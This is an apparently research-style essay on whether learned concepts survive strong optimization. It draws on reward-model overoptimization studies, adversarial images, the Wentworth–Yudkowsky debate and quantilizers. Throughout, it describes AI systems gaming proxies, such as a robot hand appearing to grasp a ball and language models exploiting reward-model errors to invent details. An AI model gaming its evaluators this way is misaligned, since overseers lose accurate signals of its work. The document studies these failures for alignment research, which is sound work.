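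## Telling a broken concept from a broken detector or a wrong target

An AI may bring about a state that scores highly on its target but is plainly bad. The concept may have broken, so that no single value of the latent fits the state. The detector may have broken, so that the latent still has a value but the detector misreports it. Or the developers may have picked the wrong latent, one that agrees with the right one on ordinary data but differs from it in this state. The score looks the same in all three cases, but a better detector helps only in the second.

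### Three failures in a container of gas

Suppose an AI has to heat the gas in a closed container from 300 K to 400 K, and the display it reports to shows 400 K.

The concept has broken if one half of the container is at 400 K and the other is at 200 K. A thermometer in the hot half is still accurate, but the gas as a whole has no single temperature. If the whole gas is still at 300 K and the AI has shone a lamp on the thermometer, the readout has broken instead.

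As an example of a wrong latent, suppose every container in the training data held the same amount of gas in the same volume. Pressure and temperature then always rose together, so the AI may have learned to pursue pressure instead of temperature. It pumps in a third more gas. Once the gas in the container settles at 300 K, its pressure is what the original amount would have had at 400 K. The pressure gauge is accurate, and the pressure is the same throughout the container, but the gas is no hotter than before.

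To tell these cases apart, someone can measure the target latent separately in several parts of the container, using instruments that played no part in the optimization.

| Failure | Independent readings of the target | Effect of a better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Broken concept | Each is accurate, but they disagree with each other | None, since there is no correct value to report |
| Broken readout | They agree with each other but not with the detector | Removes the error |
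| Wrong latent | They agree with each other and with the detector | None, since the detector was already right |

The last row looks like a success until someone also measures what people wanted, in this case the temperature.

The test for a broken concept depends on accurate individual readings. If two thermometers disagree, one of them may be faulty. To rule this out, one can seal off each chunk of gas, let it settle and measure it again with a different instrument. The failures can also occur together. A detector trained only on gases at equilibrium might report 300 K for the divided container, which is not the temperature of either half.

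### "Good" and "seems good"

For an AI trained on human ratings, the two latents that matter most are what is good and what seems good to the raters. A footnote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A touch sensor would have shown the difference, but the raters made their judgments without one.

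This is consistent with the theorem that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, because the theorem allows them to differ in rare states. Suppose "good" and "seems good" are both yes-or-no latents and differ in one state in 1,000. Knowing one leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. Replacing one with the other changes the redundancy error by at most 0.011 bits and the mediation error by at most 0.023 bits. So if "good" is approximately natural, "seems good" is too, and measuring naturality over ordinary data will not reveal which of them an AI has learned. Yet ten bits of selection are enough to make them differ every time.

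The two latents are easier to distinguish over a wider set of observables. Developers can infer how good an answer seemed from any of several raters' reactions, and how good it was from its later consequences. Similarly, once the amount of gas varies between containers, temperature alone no longer mediates between chunks, because chunks in the same container also share a density. The natural latent becomes the pair of temperature and pressure. If a concept splits in two like this when developers add new kinds of observation, their original target was ambiguous.

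Learning how people judge things helps a model predict text. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses the example of trees. Knowing how people decide whether to call something a tree helps to predict what they write, but training on internet text gives the model no comparable incentive to learn what is "actually" a tree. Targeting that second concept has the same problem as training on ratings, because the labelled examples come from people's judgments. This argument probably understates that incentive, since text also records people discovering their mistakes, such as finding out that a tree was plastic. A good predictor may therefore learn both concepts, but the developers still have to select the right one.

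Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* poses this problem in a small simulated world. In it, scientists see only the readings of two sensors. They notice a surprisingly common pattern across the readings and suppose that an unseen object, a "glider", causes it. They then train a model to predict the readings. Since the model reproduces the pattern, they expect some structure inside it to correspond to gliders. The difficulty is finding that structure rather than one that represents only the pattern of readings.

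To test for a wrong target, developers need cases in which the two candidate targets differ and someone knows the truth. For example, they could add an error that most raters would miss to an answer and check whether the score falls. This is possible for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but not for questions on which nobody can tell a good answer from a convincing one, however long they look.

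### Adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, altered too slightly for people to notice but in a way that makes a neural network misclassify it. A photograph of a frog with faint noise added still shows a frog, so the concept "frog" applies as well as it did before and the fault is in the detector.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a review of this research, describes an especially clear case. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space, a point lay on. It made no errors in 10 million samples, but its boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it would assign some points on each sphere to the other. Every point has a definite distance from the centre, so the concept cannot have broken. By the earlier rule for failures that a sample has missed, 10 million samples without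 an error no longer limit the error rate after about 22 bits of selection.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial examples arise because networks rely on patterns that predict an image's class but that people cannot see. Researchers had often treated these examples as quirks of high-dimensional spaces or of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small permitted change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation.

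They chose a different class as the target for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. An image labelled "truck" might still look like a frog, so the whole training set appeared mislabelled to a person. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The target class was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, where the target for every frog might be "truck", for example. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that relied on visible shapes would learn the wrong class for every shape.

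| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10%, so to reach 43.7% the new networks must have learned something that the faint alterations share with normal images of the target class. The same patterns could explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often by examples made for the original network.

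After other researchers examined their experiment, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made clear in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their results do not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. Gabriel Goh showed that, with random targets, the alterations leaked a little visible information into the new labels. This leakage cannot explain the results obtained when a fixed rule set the targets.

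An alteration that fools only one network is clearly a readout failure. One that fools many independently trained networks suggests that they have all learned the same variable in place of "frog", one that agrees with it on ordinary photographs. If a developer had defined the target by what such networks detect, that variable would be a wrong latent. These experiments did not test whether the shared pattern mediates between parts of an image or can be read from each part, so whether it is a natural latent is unknown. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the failures to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere. If that is right, the problem lies in the network's internals, and so in the readout.

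The most encouraging evidence that such errors can be removed comes from adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for alterations that make the network misclassify an image, then train it to classify the altered images correctly. Before the 2019 experiment, Madry and colleagues had trained a network this way on handwritten digits. The search then had to make much larger changes to cause an error, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. Partway through such a change, the image is not clearly either digit, so a strong enough search can go from fooling the detector to breaking the concept.

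*Ironing Out the Squiggles* also reviews a later study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found something similar with photographs. Somewhat larger alterations, designed to fool adversarially trained networks, also changed the judgments of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations measured up to 30 on a scale where two different photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random alterations of that size had no effect on people. The network's errors had become more like human ones, which is progress if human perception defines the concept, but otherwise it means that an optimizer can fool people as well as the network.

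The review concludes that better training may eventually remove most such errors. A commenter replied that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a source of correct labels, and that developers would have neither against a superintelligent optimizer free to change anything in the world. This objection seems right for broad goals, but it is weaker for a detector whose possible inputs the developers can control.

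### Optimizing against a reward model

Reward models give the best measurements of how a learned score diverges from its target as optimization increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to stand in for true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

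They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model to the optimized one. Two curves fitted the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α is roughly the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly improvement turns into decline. On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or at most 16 bits of selection. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

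Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. A language model can change in many ways unrelated to the score, which is one reason to expect such differences. So if one method is still safe at a given divergence, that is little evidence that another method is safe there too.

Later work has confirmed the gap but not any one exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a test with up to 405 samples. Of the three sets of chosen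 answers, the standard model's had the highest scores from the model that chose them but the lowest from the gold model.

The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent, normally distributed number:

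gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Doubling the limit set by the data requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that the peak score grows very slowly with more comparisons but hardly separates the two formulas.

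The most recent results look less like collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and measured quality by the average score from two gold models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. But the gold score levelled off without falling much. They attribute this to a KL divergence penalty that kept the models close to their starting point.

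Wang and colleagues' proxies also help distinguish a broken readout from a wrong latent. Two of them, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, used the same pool of preference data and were equally accurate on new comparisons. The team asked the optimized models about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but they didn't answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

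If both proxies had learned a single "seems good" latent, the models should have gone wrong in similar ways. The opposite results suggest that much of the failure lay in the individual readouts. Some of the failure was shared, however, because when an answer adopted a wrong suggestion from the user, the gold score was clearly lower but both proxy scores stayed about the same.

Agreement between proxies is also a poor check once an optimizer has optimized against both. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model with the lower of two proxies' scores, judges preferred its answers to the starting model's in 61% of comparisons, compared with 67% for a model trained on one proxy.

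None of these experiments can show a broken concept, because the gold model gives every answer a single score, which assumes that quality always has a value. The gold model also defines that value, so the experiments cannot show a difference between what raters prefer and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names this as its main limitation. The experiments show that a proxy can diverge from its target, either because it measures quality inaccurately or because it has learned something else, such as length. None of them measured mediation or redundancy.

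### An experiment that would isolate a broken concept

To test whether the concept itself breaks, researchers would have to rule out a broken detector and a wrong target in advance. They could do this with a simulated gas. The simulation records every molecule, so they could compute the temperature of each chunk directly, without a learned detector. They could then have the optimizer target the average of those temperatures, or some other combination chosen beforehand.

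The gas would have to be large. With only 100 atoms, an optimizer could reach the divided state just by drawing samples, but the temperature is then not a good natural latent to begin with, because the 50 atoms in one half are only enough to estimate a temperature of 300 K to within about 35 K. With enough atoms for the chunks to give closely matching temperature estimates, sampling would never find the divided state, so the optimizer would need heaters and pumps that it could apply to some chunks and not others.

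As the optimizer became stronger, the researchers would record:

- the spread between the temperatures of different chunks,
- the log loss of predictors that estimate the latent from one chunk, without retraining them,
- the mediation error over many runs, given the latent,
- the same errors for a more detailed latent, such as a separate temperature for each half.

The concept has broken if the chunks' temperatures disagree by much more than they did in ordinary runs. A low error for the more detailed latent would show that this latent had replaced it. A second optimizer that could only heat the gas evenly would serve as a control. If its gas reached equally unusual temperatures and the chunks still agreed, then uneven heating, not the rarity of the states, would have caused the break.

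For language models, the equivalent would be to score separate parts of an answer, or separate consequences of it, and check whether they still indicate the same quality under optimization. A modest start would be to report how closely several gold models agree on optimized answers. Wang and colleagues' two gold models had a correlation of 0.925 on answers from before optimization. A lower correlation afterwards could mean that "quality" no longer had a single value, or that one of the gold models was wrong.

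## Whether a capable system would push a concept to its extremes

In the reward-model experiments, researchers deliberately optimized hard for a high score. A capable AI might never push a concept that hard. If it uses the concept only to describe the world or to produce ordinary examples, it stays close to the data over which the concept was natural. The concept is at risk when something searches for states that score extremely high on it, and researchers disagree about whether capable systems would contain or undergo such a search.

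### Wentworth's case for aiming a search

Wentworth's own plan for alignment, which he calls "retargeting the search," depends on such a search. He expects capable AIs to share most human concepts, and hopes that they will also contain a general-purpose search process, a component that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would find a suitable concept inside the AI and make it the goal of the search. The search would presumably select on the AI's own estimate of the concept, not on the latent itself.

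A simpler route, which Wentworth described in an earlier essay, "Alignment By Default", relies on ordinary training. If a network already has a concept close to what people want, a little further training might make the network pursue it. He gave this roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects the network to have the concept, so most of his doubt is about the training.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would follow if he were wrong about shared concepts. In the most extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's own terms would be too long to fit in the AI. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would then use its own notion of "humans", and might replace people with something that fit that notion but needed fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world. He gives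 about 10–20% weight to the view that human concepts basically fail to translate. If most of them do translate, the technical approaches that this failure would rule out remain possible.

One commenter was less worried about odd concepts because an AI that maximized a strange notion of "human" might still produce beings who were human in the ways that matter, as an uploaded mind could be. This is possible, since extreme states are not always bad, but the commenter gave no reason to expect it.

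To show how an AI could be capable without using human concepts, Wentworth imagines one that models the whole world as quantum fields. People are somewhere in the model, but the AI never needs the concept of a person to make a prediction. A reader objected that the AI could still find out what people mean by a word by predicting how a person would answer a question about it.

Another reader replied that this works only while there is a real person to predict. An AI rewarded in training for matching a philosopher's judgments might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. Once the philosopher leaves, those sound waves have nothing to do with moral judgments, but the AI can still maximize the function it learned. Test data held back from training would not expose the problem if the philosopher was also in the room when researchers collected them. The AI would have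 learned the wrong latent, as when it pursued pressure instead of temperature.

Nobody in the discussion thought that a real AI would compute with quantum fields. The objector also expected training on large amounts of English to favour the concepts of English speakers. But the example doesn't depend on the physics, because any feature that always accompanied the philosopher's judgments in training could take their place.

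A third reader expected that an AI that predicts much better than people would need different concepts, even though it would understand the human ones. An adult can understand a four-year-old's idea that governments do bad things because they contain Evil people, without using it to decide how to vote. The translation theorem doesn't rule out such a difference in concepts, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions.

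### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known pessimists about AI alignment. In a post, Wentworth interprets him as basically rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, and cites a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Yudkowsky's own comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* is more moderate. He expects some overlap in concepts used only to predict the natural world, and writes that "it wouldn't surprise me to find distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and much less in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

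Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". How easy something is depends on the effort a mind has to make, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky grants that this concept may be general enough that an AI would have a counterpart anyway.

He is more concerned about the concepts that alignment needs: "Corrigibility and actual human values are both heavily reflective concepts." Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If he is right, finding that people and AIs share the concepts of temperature and electrons is weak evidence that they share the concepts people would want to use as goals.

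Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can "robustly point the AI in any builder-intended direction whatsoever", even if the AI has a reasonably short translation of what its builders intend. He guessed that this doubt accounted for more of the disagreement.

Wentworth disagreed with that guess, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to point an AI robustly either. His hopes rest on other techniques, such as retargeting the search. About a year and a half later, he responded to the point about reflective concepts. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do. But he said an AI that predicts people might need the concept of what *people* find easy, and its designers could use that concept as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it by default. He also said he would first use a strong AI for science and engineering, such as running uploaded human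 minds, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts.

By then Wentworth also suspected that corrigibility might not be reflective. Yudkowsky had described it by asking how an AI prone to mistakes would want a second AI to behave if it had to build one. That description is very reflective, but the same behaviour might have another description that is not.

Another commenter expected any efficient model of people to represent their values explicitly. Knowing what people are trying to value makes it easier to predict their imperfect attempts to explain it, just as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. But the commenter saw little reason for the AI's own goals to resemble these values by default, so the argument supports Wentworth's claim about shared concepts but doesn't settle how to point an AI at them.

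Instructions in ordinary language don't settle that either. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that the result still depends on which concept the network connects with the words. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful, because AIs will plausibly have concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have aimed human motives directly at inclusive genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. But the argument doesn't show what would happen if an AI pursued a concept like honesty to an extreme.

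Readers of Wentworth's post also disagreed about the evidence from inside neural networks. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders to break a network's activations into many features, each active only occasionally. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and was related to features for San Francisco and Alcatraz. One reader considered such results fairly conclusive evidence for natural abstractions.

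The first author on OpenAI's GPT-4 paper replied that people overrate how understandable these features are. A neuron in the older model GPT-2 seemed to detect the word "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word and turned out to detect "don't stop" and "won't stop". A feature can also seem clear in the examples that activate it most strongly but make little sense in those that activate it weakly. Wentworth thought the results were weak evidence either way.

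Even a feature with a clear meaning would need another test if an AI were going to optimize the concept it represents. Researchers usually examine the feature's strongest activations within a dataset of ordinary text, but an optimizer could look for inputs that no dataset contains.

### What remains after finding the concept

Simon Skade, who also commented on the post, thinks that natural abstractions very likely exist in some sense but that much of the difficulty lies elsewhere. His list of remaining problems includes the following:

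- Some things people value, such as awe and laughter, may be natural only for minds built like human ones.
- A smarter AI will have better models, and its concepts will move away from ours. A nineteenth-century doctor grouped symptoms into diseases, while an AI with a detailed model of the immune system might explain the same symptoms in other terms.
- A concept is not yet a goal. Designers also have to combine concepts into descriptions of whole states of the world and specify which states are better.
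- An AI's goal may drift as it becomes more capable, for example because it makes early mistakes or because some part of it pursues a different goal.
- AIs will not contain a retargetable general-purpose search by default. They are more likely to contain many patched-together ways of optimizing.

The last problem weakens Wentworth's plan, but it also weakens the argument that concepts will break. If an AI has no single search process, researchers can't retarget one, but the AI may also not push any one concept as far as possible.

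Another critic of the plan asked what it would mean to retarget a person. It might be possible to make someone work on a maths problem for ten minutes. Making them devote their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder, because their other habits, principles and relationships would start to influence them again. An AI that resembled a person in this way would optimize a concept in short bursts, subject to many other influences.

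A system that doesn't push a concept to its extremes might later start to. *Coherence arguments* claim that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, because it otherwise wastes resources. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists these arguments among the usual reasons to expect goal-directed AI, along with the economic value of goal-directed systems and the possibility that training produces them by accident. She presents these reasons as part of an argument that she thinks has holes.

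The choice of alignment target also matters. A reader of *The Plan 2022 Update* welcomed Wentworth's move from making an AI learn all human values towards targets like corrigibility. The reader considered corrigibility incompatible with maximizing expected utility, and asked whether Wentworth now expected people to be able to build an advanced AI that would not become an expected utility maximizer. If people can't, making corrigibility the target may not keep the AI corrigible.

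### Normal faces and maximal faces

One of Grace's objections is to Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worthless if they lacked one essential part. She argues that faces could be called fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks that learn to generate faces from photographs do not usually leave out the nose.

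This is good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without missing an essential part. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the relevant image is the one that scores highest for being a face. A face generator produces images like its training data, but an AI that uses a concept as a goal looks for the state with the highest score.

"The most facelike image" could mean the centre of a generator's distribution. One commenter looked for this by setting all of a generator's random inputs to zero, and got a normal face. The phrase could also mean the image that a face classifier rates most highly. Searching for that image without any other constraint tends to produce distorted patterns.

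The same distinction applies to writing. According to another commenter, the most probable essay under a language model would be one word long, or one word repeated many times if the model corrected for length. Someone who wants the best essay, rather than the most probable or a typical one, needs a reliable way to judge quality, even among essays unlike those in the data.

Sampling and maximizing are the two ends of a scale. Suppose a generator produces images with distribution P, and a classifier gives each image x a score s(x) between 0 and 1. We can favour high scores by sampling from

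Q(x) = P(x) · s(x)^w / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At w = 0, this is ordinary sampling. As w increases, it approaches choosing only the images with the highest score.

For example, suppose one image in 1,000 is a real face with a score of 0.99, one in a million is a meaningless pattern with a score of 0.9999, and all others score zero. At w = 1, the small difference in score hardly matters, and about one sampled image in 1,000 is a meaningless pattern while the rest are faces. This is about 10 bits of selection, because faces are rare under P. Under stronger selection, the difference in score determines the result. Half of the images are meaningless patterns at w ≈ 694, and more than 99.9% are at w = 1,400, where the selection has reached about 20 bits.

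Staying close to the data also limits what a system can do. One participant predicted that if a classifier guided a generator towards faces, and the generator had been trained on every kind of image except faces, it would produce strange, nightmarish images. Good plans might also need to be unlike anything in the data. Another participant replied that people have little trouble planning unusual futures, and that a model could extend its range by training on its own simulations. Training on simulations might work for prediction, but it would change the reference distribution, so developers would have to recheck that the target concept was natural.

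### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues against building agents that maximize an evaluation of their plans. He expects such an agent to look for plans that exploit errors in the evaluation. He thinks an agent can have values without maximizing an evaluation of its plans.

Turner gives the example of a relationship he values. His mind has some concept of the relationship that influences his decisions. He says that if he somehow considered a plan that activated this concept as strongly as possible, he would be very inclined to follow it. But he isn't trying to maximize the activation, so he doesn't expect to find such a plan or want to look for one. His values help determine which plans he considers.

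This gives less protection as the search widens. Suppose one plan in a million would fool a person's judgment. If they consider eight plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one is misleading is about eight in a million. If they consider a million, the chance is about 63%, and if a misleading plan is present, someone who picks the highest-rated plan will probably pick a misleading one. A person who considers a few familiar plans can therefore manage with imperfect concepts, but an AI that searches very widely cannot rely on the same safeguard.

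Turner could reply that a sensible agent would choose not to search so widely with an evaluation it knew was unreliable. The agent would then need to recognize the danger and have a less risky way to solve difficult problems.

### Must safety properties withstand adversarial search?

If Turner is right, a safe agent might not need concepts that survive every attempt to exploit them. One participant in a related debate asked why a safety property should need to withstand adversarial search at all. If a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake.

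A reply was that ordinary planning can be adversarial without any intent to deceive. Suppose an agent has three networks: one suggests actions, one predicts their results and one rates the predicted outcomes. The agent uses them to search through many sequences of actions, then follows the sequence with the highest rating. If the rating network greatly overrates a few outcomes, the search will tend to find them.

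A defender of Turner's view objected that this treats planning as separate from the rest of the agent. Suppose an agent has learned to value diamonds, but would mistake an artificial substance called a "liemond" for one. During training, it received rewards for thinking about geology, which led it to diamonds, but never for thinking about how to fool its own diamond concept. So although it would accept a liemond, it may have no reason to look for a way to make one.

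The other participant thought the agent could find liemonds without looking for fakes. If they were easier to make than diamonds and the agent rated them as highly, making them would seem like an obvious plan.

Training might not remove this tendency. Suppose the agent finds an error in its ratings every 100 steps and trainers take 50 steps to correct each one. During those 50 steps, the agent's habit of trying strange plans brings rewards. The trainers then correct the rating but may not penalize the habit, so the agent might keep it and use it to find new errors once the environment changes. The defender replied that habits leading to real diamonds would bring more reward overall and gradually outweigh this one. The defender accepted that an agent could exploit errors in its values, but not that it necessarily would.

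The reward-model experiments show that a reward model's errors can affect an agent's behaviour even when the agent isn't trying to find them. Training favoured whatever scored highly, so the models that learned to invent details about nonexistent things didn't have to look for those errors themselves.

Turner's argument is therefore strongest for an agent's own planning after training, and weaker while trainers are optimizing the agent to maximize a score. But the experiments used narrow measures of answer quality, and don't show what a more reflective agent would do if it knew its concepts were unreliable.

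### Three questions for a particular system

How far a system pushes a concept depends partly on whether it maximizes or samples. A network that only imitates ordinary human plans applies little selection to them, while a system that generates many plans and follows the highest-rated one applies more. The training process also matters, because a language model may generate its answers by sampling even though reinforcement learning has already shifted the whole distribution towards high scores.

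If a system draws its plans from the reference distribution, the number of plans it considers limits how strongly it can select. This limit doesn't apply if the system can build new plans by repeatedly improving earlier ones, in which case it may reach very unlikely states after only a few steps.

Whether a capable system would push a concept to its extremes depends partly on whether its goal rewards ever more of the concept or only enough of it. If the goal is to heat a gas to at least 400 K, and 1% of ordinary states satisfy it, choosing one of those states at random takes 6.6 bits of selection, however capable the system is. If the goal is to make the gas as hot as possible, each improvement in capability can take the gas further from ordinary states. Even a limited goal can lead to extremes if the system maximizes the probability of having achieved it, because it may keep adding heaters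 and thermometers to become slightly more certain of success. To prevent this, the search has to be limited as well as the temperature, as it is in a quantilizer.

Wentworth's plan would use a powerful search, and whether that search pushes a concept to its extremes depends a lot on the goal he gives it. If the goal is to solve a scientific or engineering problem with a definite solution, like those he would want to solve first, the search can stop once it finds one, but a goal like "as much human flourishing as possible" has no such stopping point.

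## Limiting or revising the target when the conditions run out

Developers who expect a concept to stop being natural under strong optimization can limit how far the optimizer goes, so that it stays where mediation and redundancy still roughly hold, but this reduces performance. They can instead replace the concept once those conditions fail, but then someone has to notice the failure and decide what the old goal means under the new concept.

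### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximize. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor shows that choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. These bounds hold for any cost that is never negative, even if the designers don't know what it is.

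The reason is that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. It therefore applies at most log2(1/q) bits of selection, and its bound has the same form as the earlier bound on redundancy error, with 1/q in place of 2^k:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution

Redundancy error fits this formula because log loss is never negative. A fixed predictor estimates the latent from one observable, and the cost of an action is the predictor's average log loss over the states the action leads to.

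In the earlier example, an error of 0.001 bits and a tolerance of 0.1 bits allowed a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, of selection. An AI with this budget can choose at random from the top 1% of actions. It can also draw 100 actions and take the best, which *Explained simply quantilizers* describes as simpler and almost as good. The best of 100 falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, but either method has roughly a 10% chance of picking an action from the top 0.1%.

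The 0.001 bits must be an average over the states that the base actions lead to. If those states differ from the ones in the training data, an error measured on that data is the wrong starting point.

No strategy that keeps costs this low achieves a higher expected score. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base distribution does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action. A guarantee against every possible cost therefore needs a cap on how much more likely any action can become. Under that cap, the best strategy is to raise the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to the limit and drop the rest.

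One objection to any agent that settles for a good enough result is that it might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the action has a very low probability in the base distribution. For example, if people would take such an action once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions would take it at most once in ten million.

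### What the bound leaves out

The factor of 100 does not apply to mediation. If mediation is exact under the base distribution, choosing from the top 1% can still create up to 6.6 bits of dependence between the observables. If the mediation error starts at 0.001 bits, the earlier bound allows it to reach about 9.4 bits. Mediation error compares a distribution with the product of its own factors, and selection changes those factors too, so the error is not the average of a fixed function of the outcome. The factor of 100 would hold for selection on the latent itself, but not for selection on a detector's readings.

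The base distribution must also be safe. If ordinary human actions cause a serious accident once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of those actions could cause one in 100 decisions. Making the base distribution more accurate can make the quantilizer less useful. A model that predicts a person almost perfectly may put nearly all its probability on one action, and the quantilizer would then imitate that person.

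Repeated decisions can use up the budget quickly. Suppose an AI makes ten decisions, choosing from the top 1% each time, and the result depends on all ten together. Some sequences of actions could become 100^10 times as likely, which is 66 bits of selection. To stay within 6.6 bits overall, the AI would have to choose from the top 63% each time. If the costs of the separate decisions add up, the factor of 100 still applies to the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by making a similar assumption, with an unknown penalty in the reward instead of an arbitrary cost. That assumption would not hold for an AI that heats a gas in ten steps, because whether the gas ends up with a single temperature depends on where the heat went in every step.

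*When to use quantilization* also shows how the best strategy depends on what the score omits. It treats an action's true value as its score plus a hidden term. Suppose the hidden term can only be a loss, and this loss averages L under the base distribution. Then a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of that distribution has an average true value of at least its average score minus L/q.

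| Fraction of actions kept | Average score | Largest possible average loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| 0.33% | 3.02 | 0.30 | 2.72 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10.00 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is best when q, the top fraction used, is about a third of a percent. As q shrinks further, the average score rises slowly, while the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q.

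If every possible hidden loss is small, maximizing the score may be better than quantilizing. If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee, because a quantilizer could keep actions with hidden harms and drop the ones whose hidden benefits would have offset them. *When to use quantilization* considers unlimited gains and losses the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to narrower tasks.

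Quantilizers are also hard to build. How to train one is an open problem, according to a reply in a newsletter from the research organization Forethought. Sampling is practical for the top 1%, but reaching the top millionth would take about a million samples per decision.

### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The penalty also limits optimization, but KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even if a few outputs become vastly more likely.

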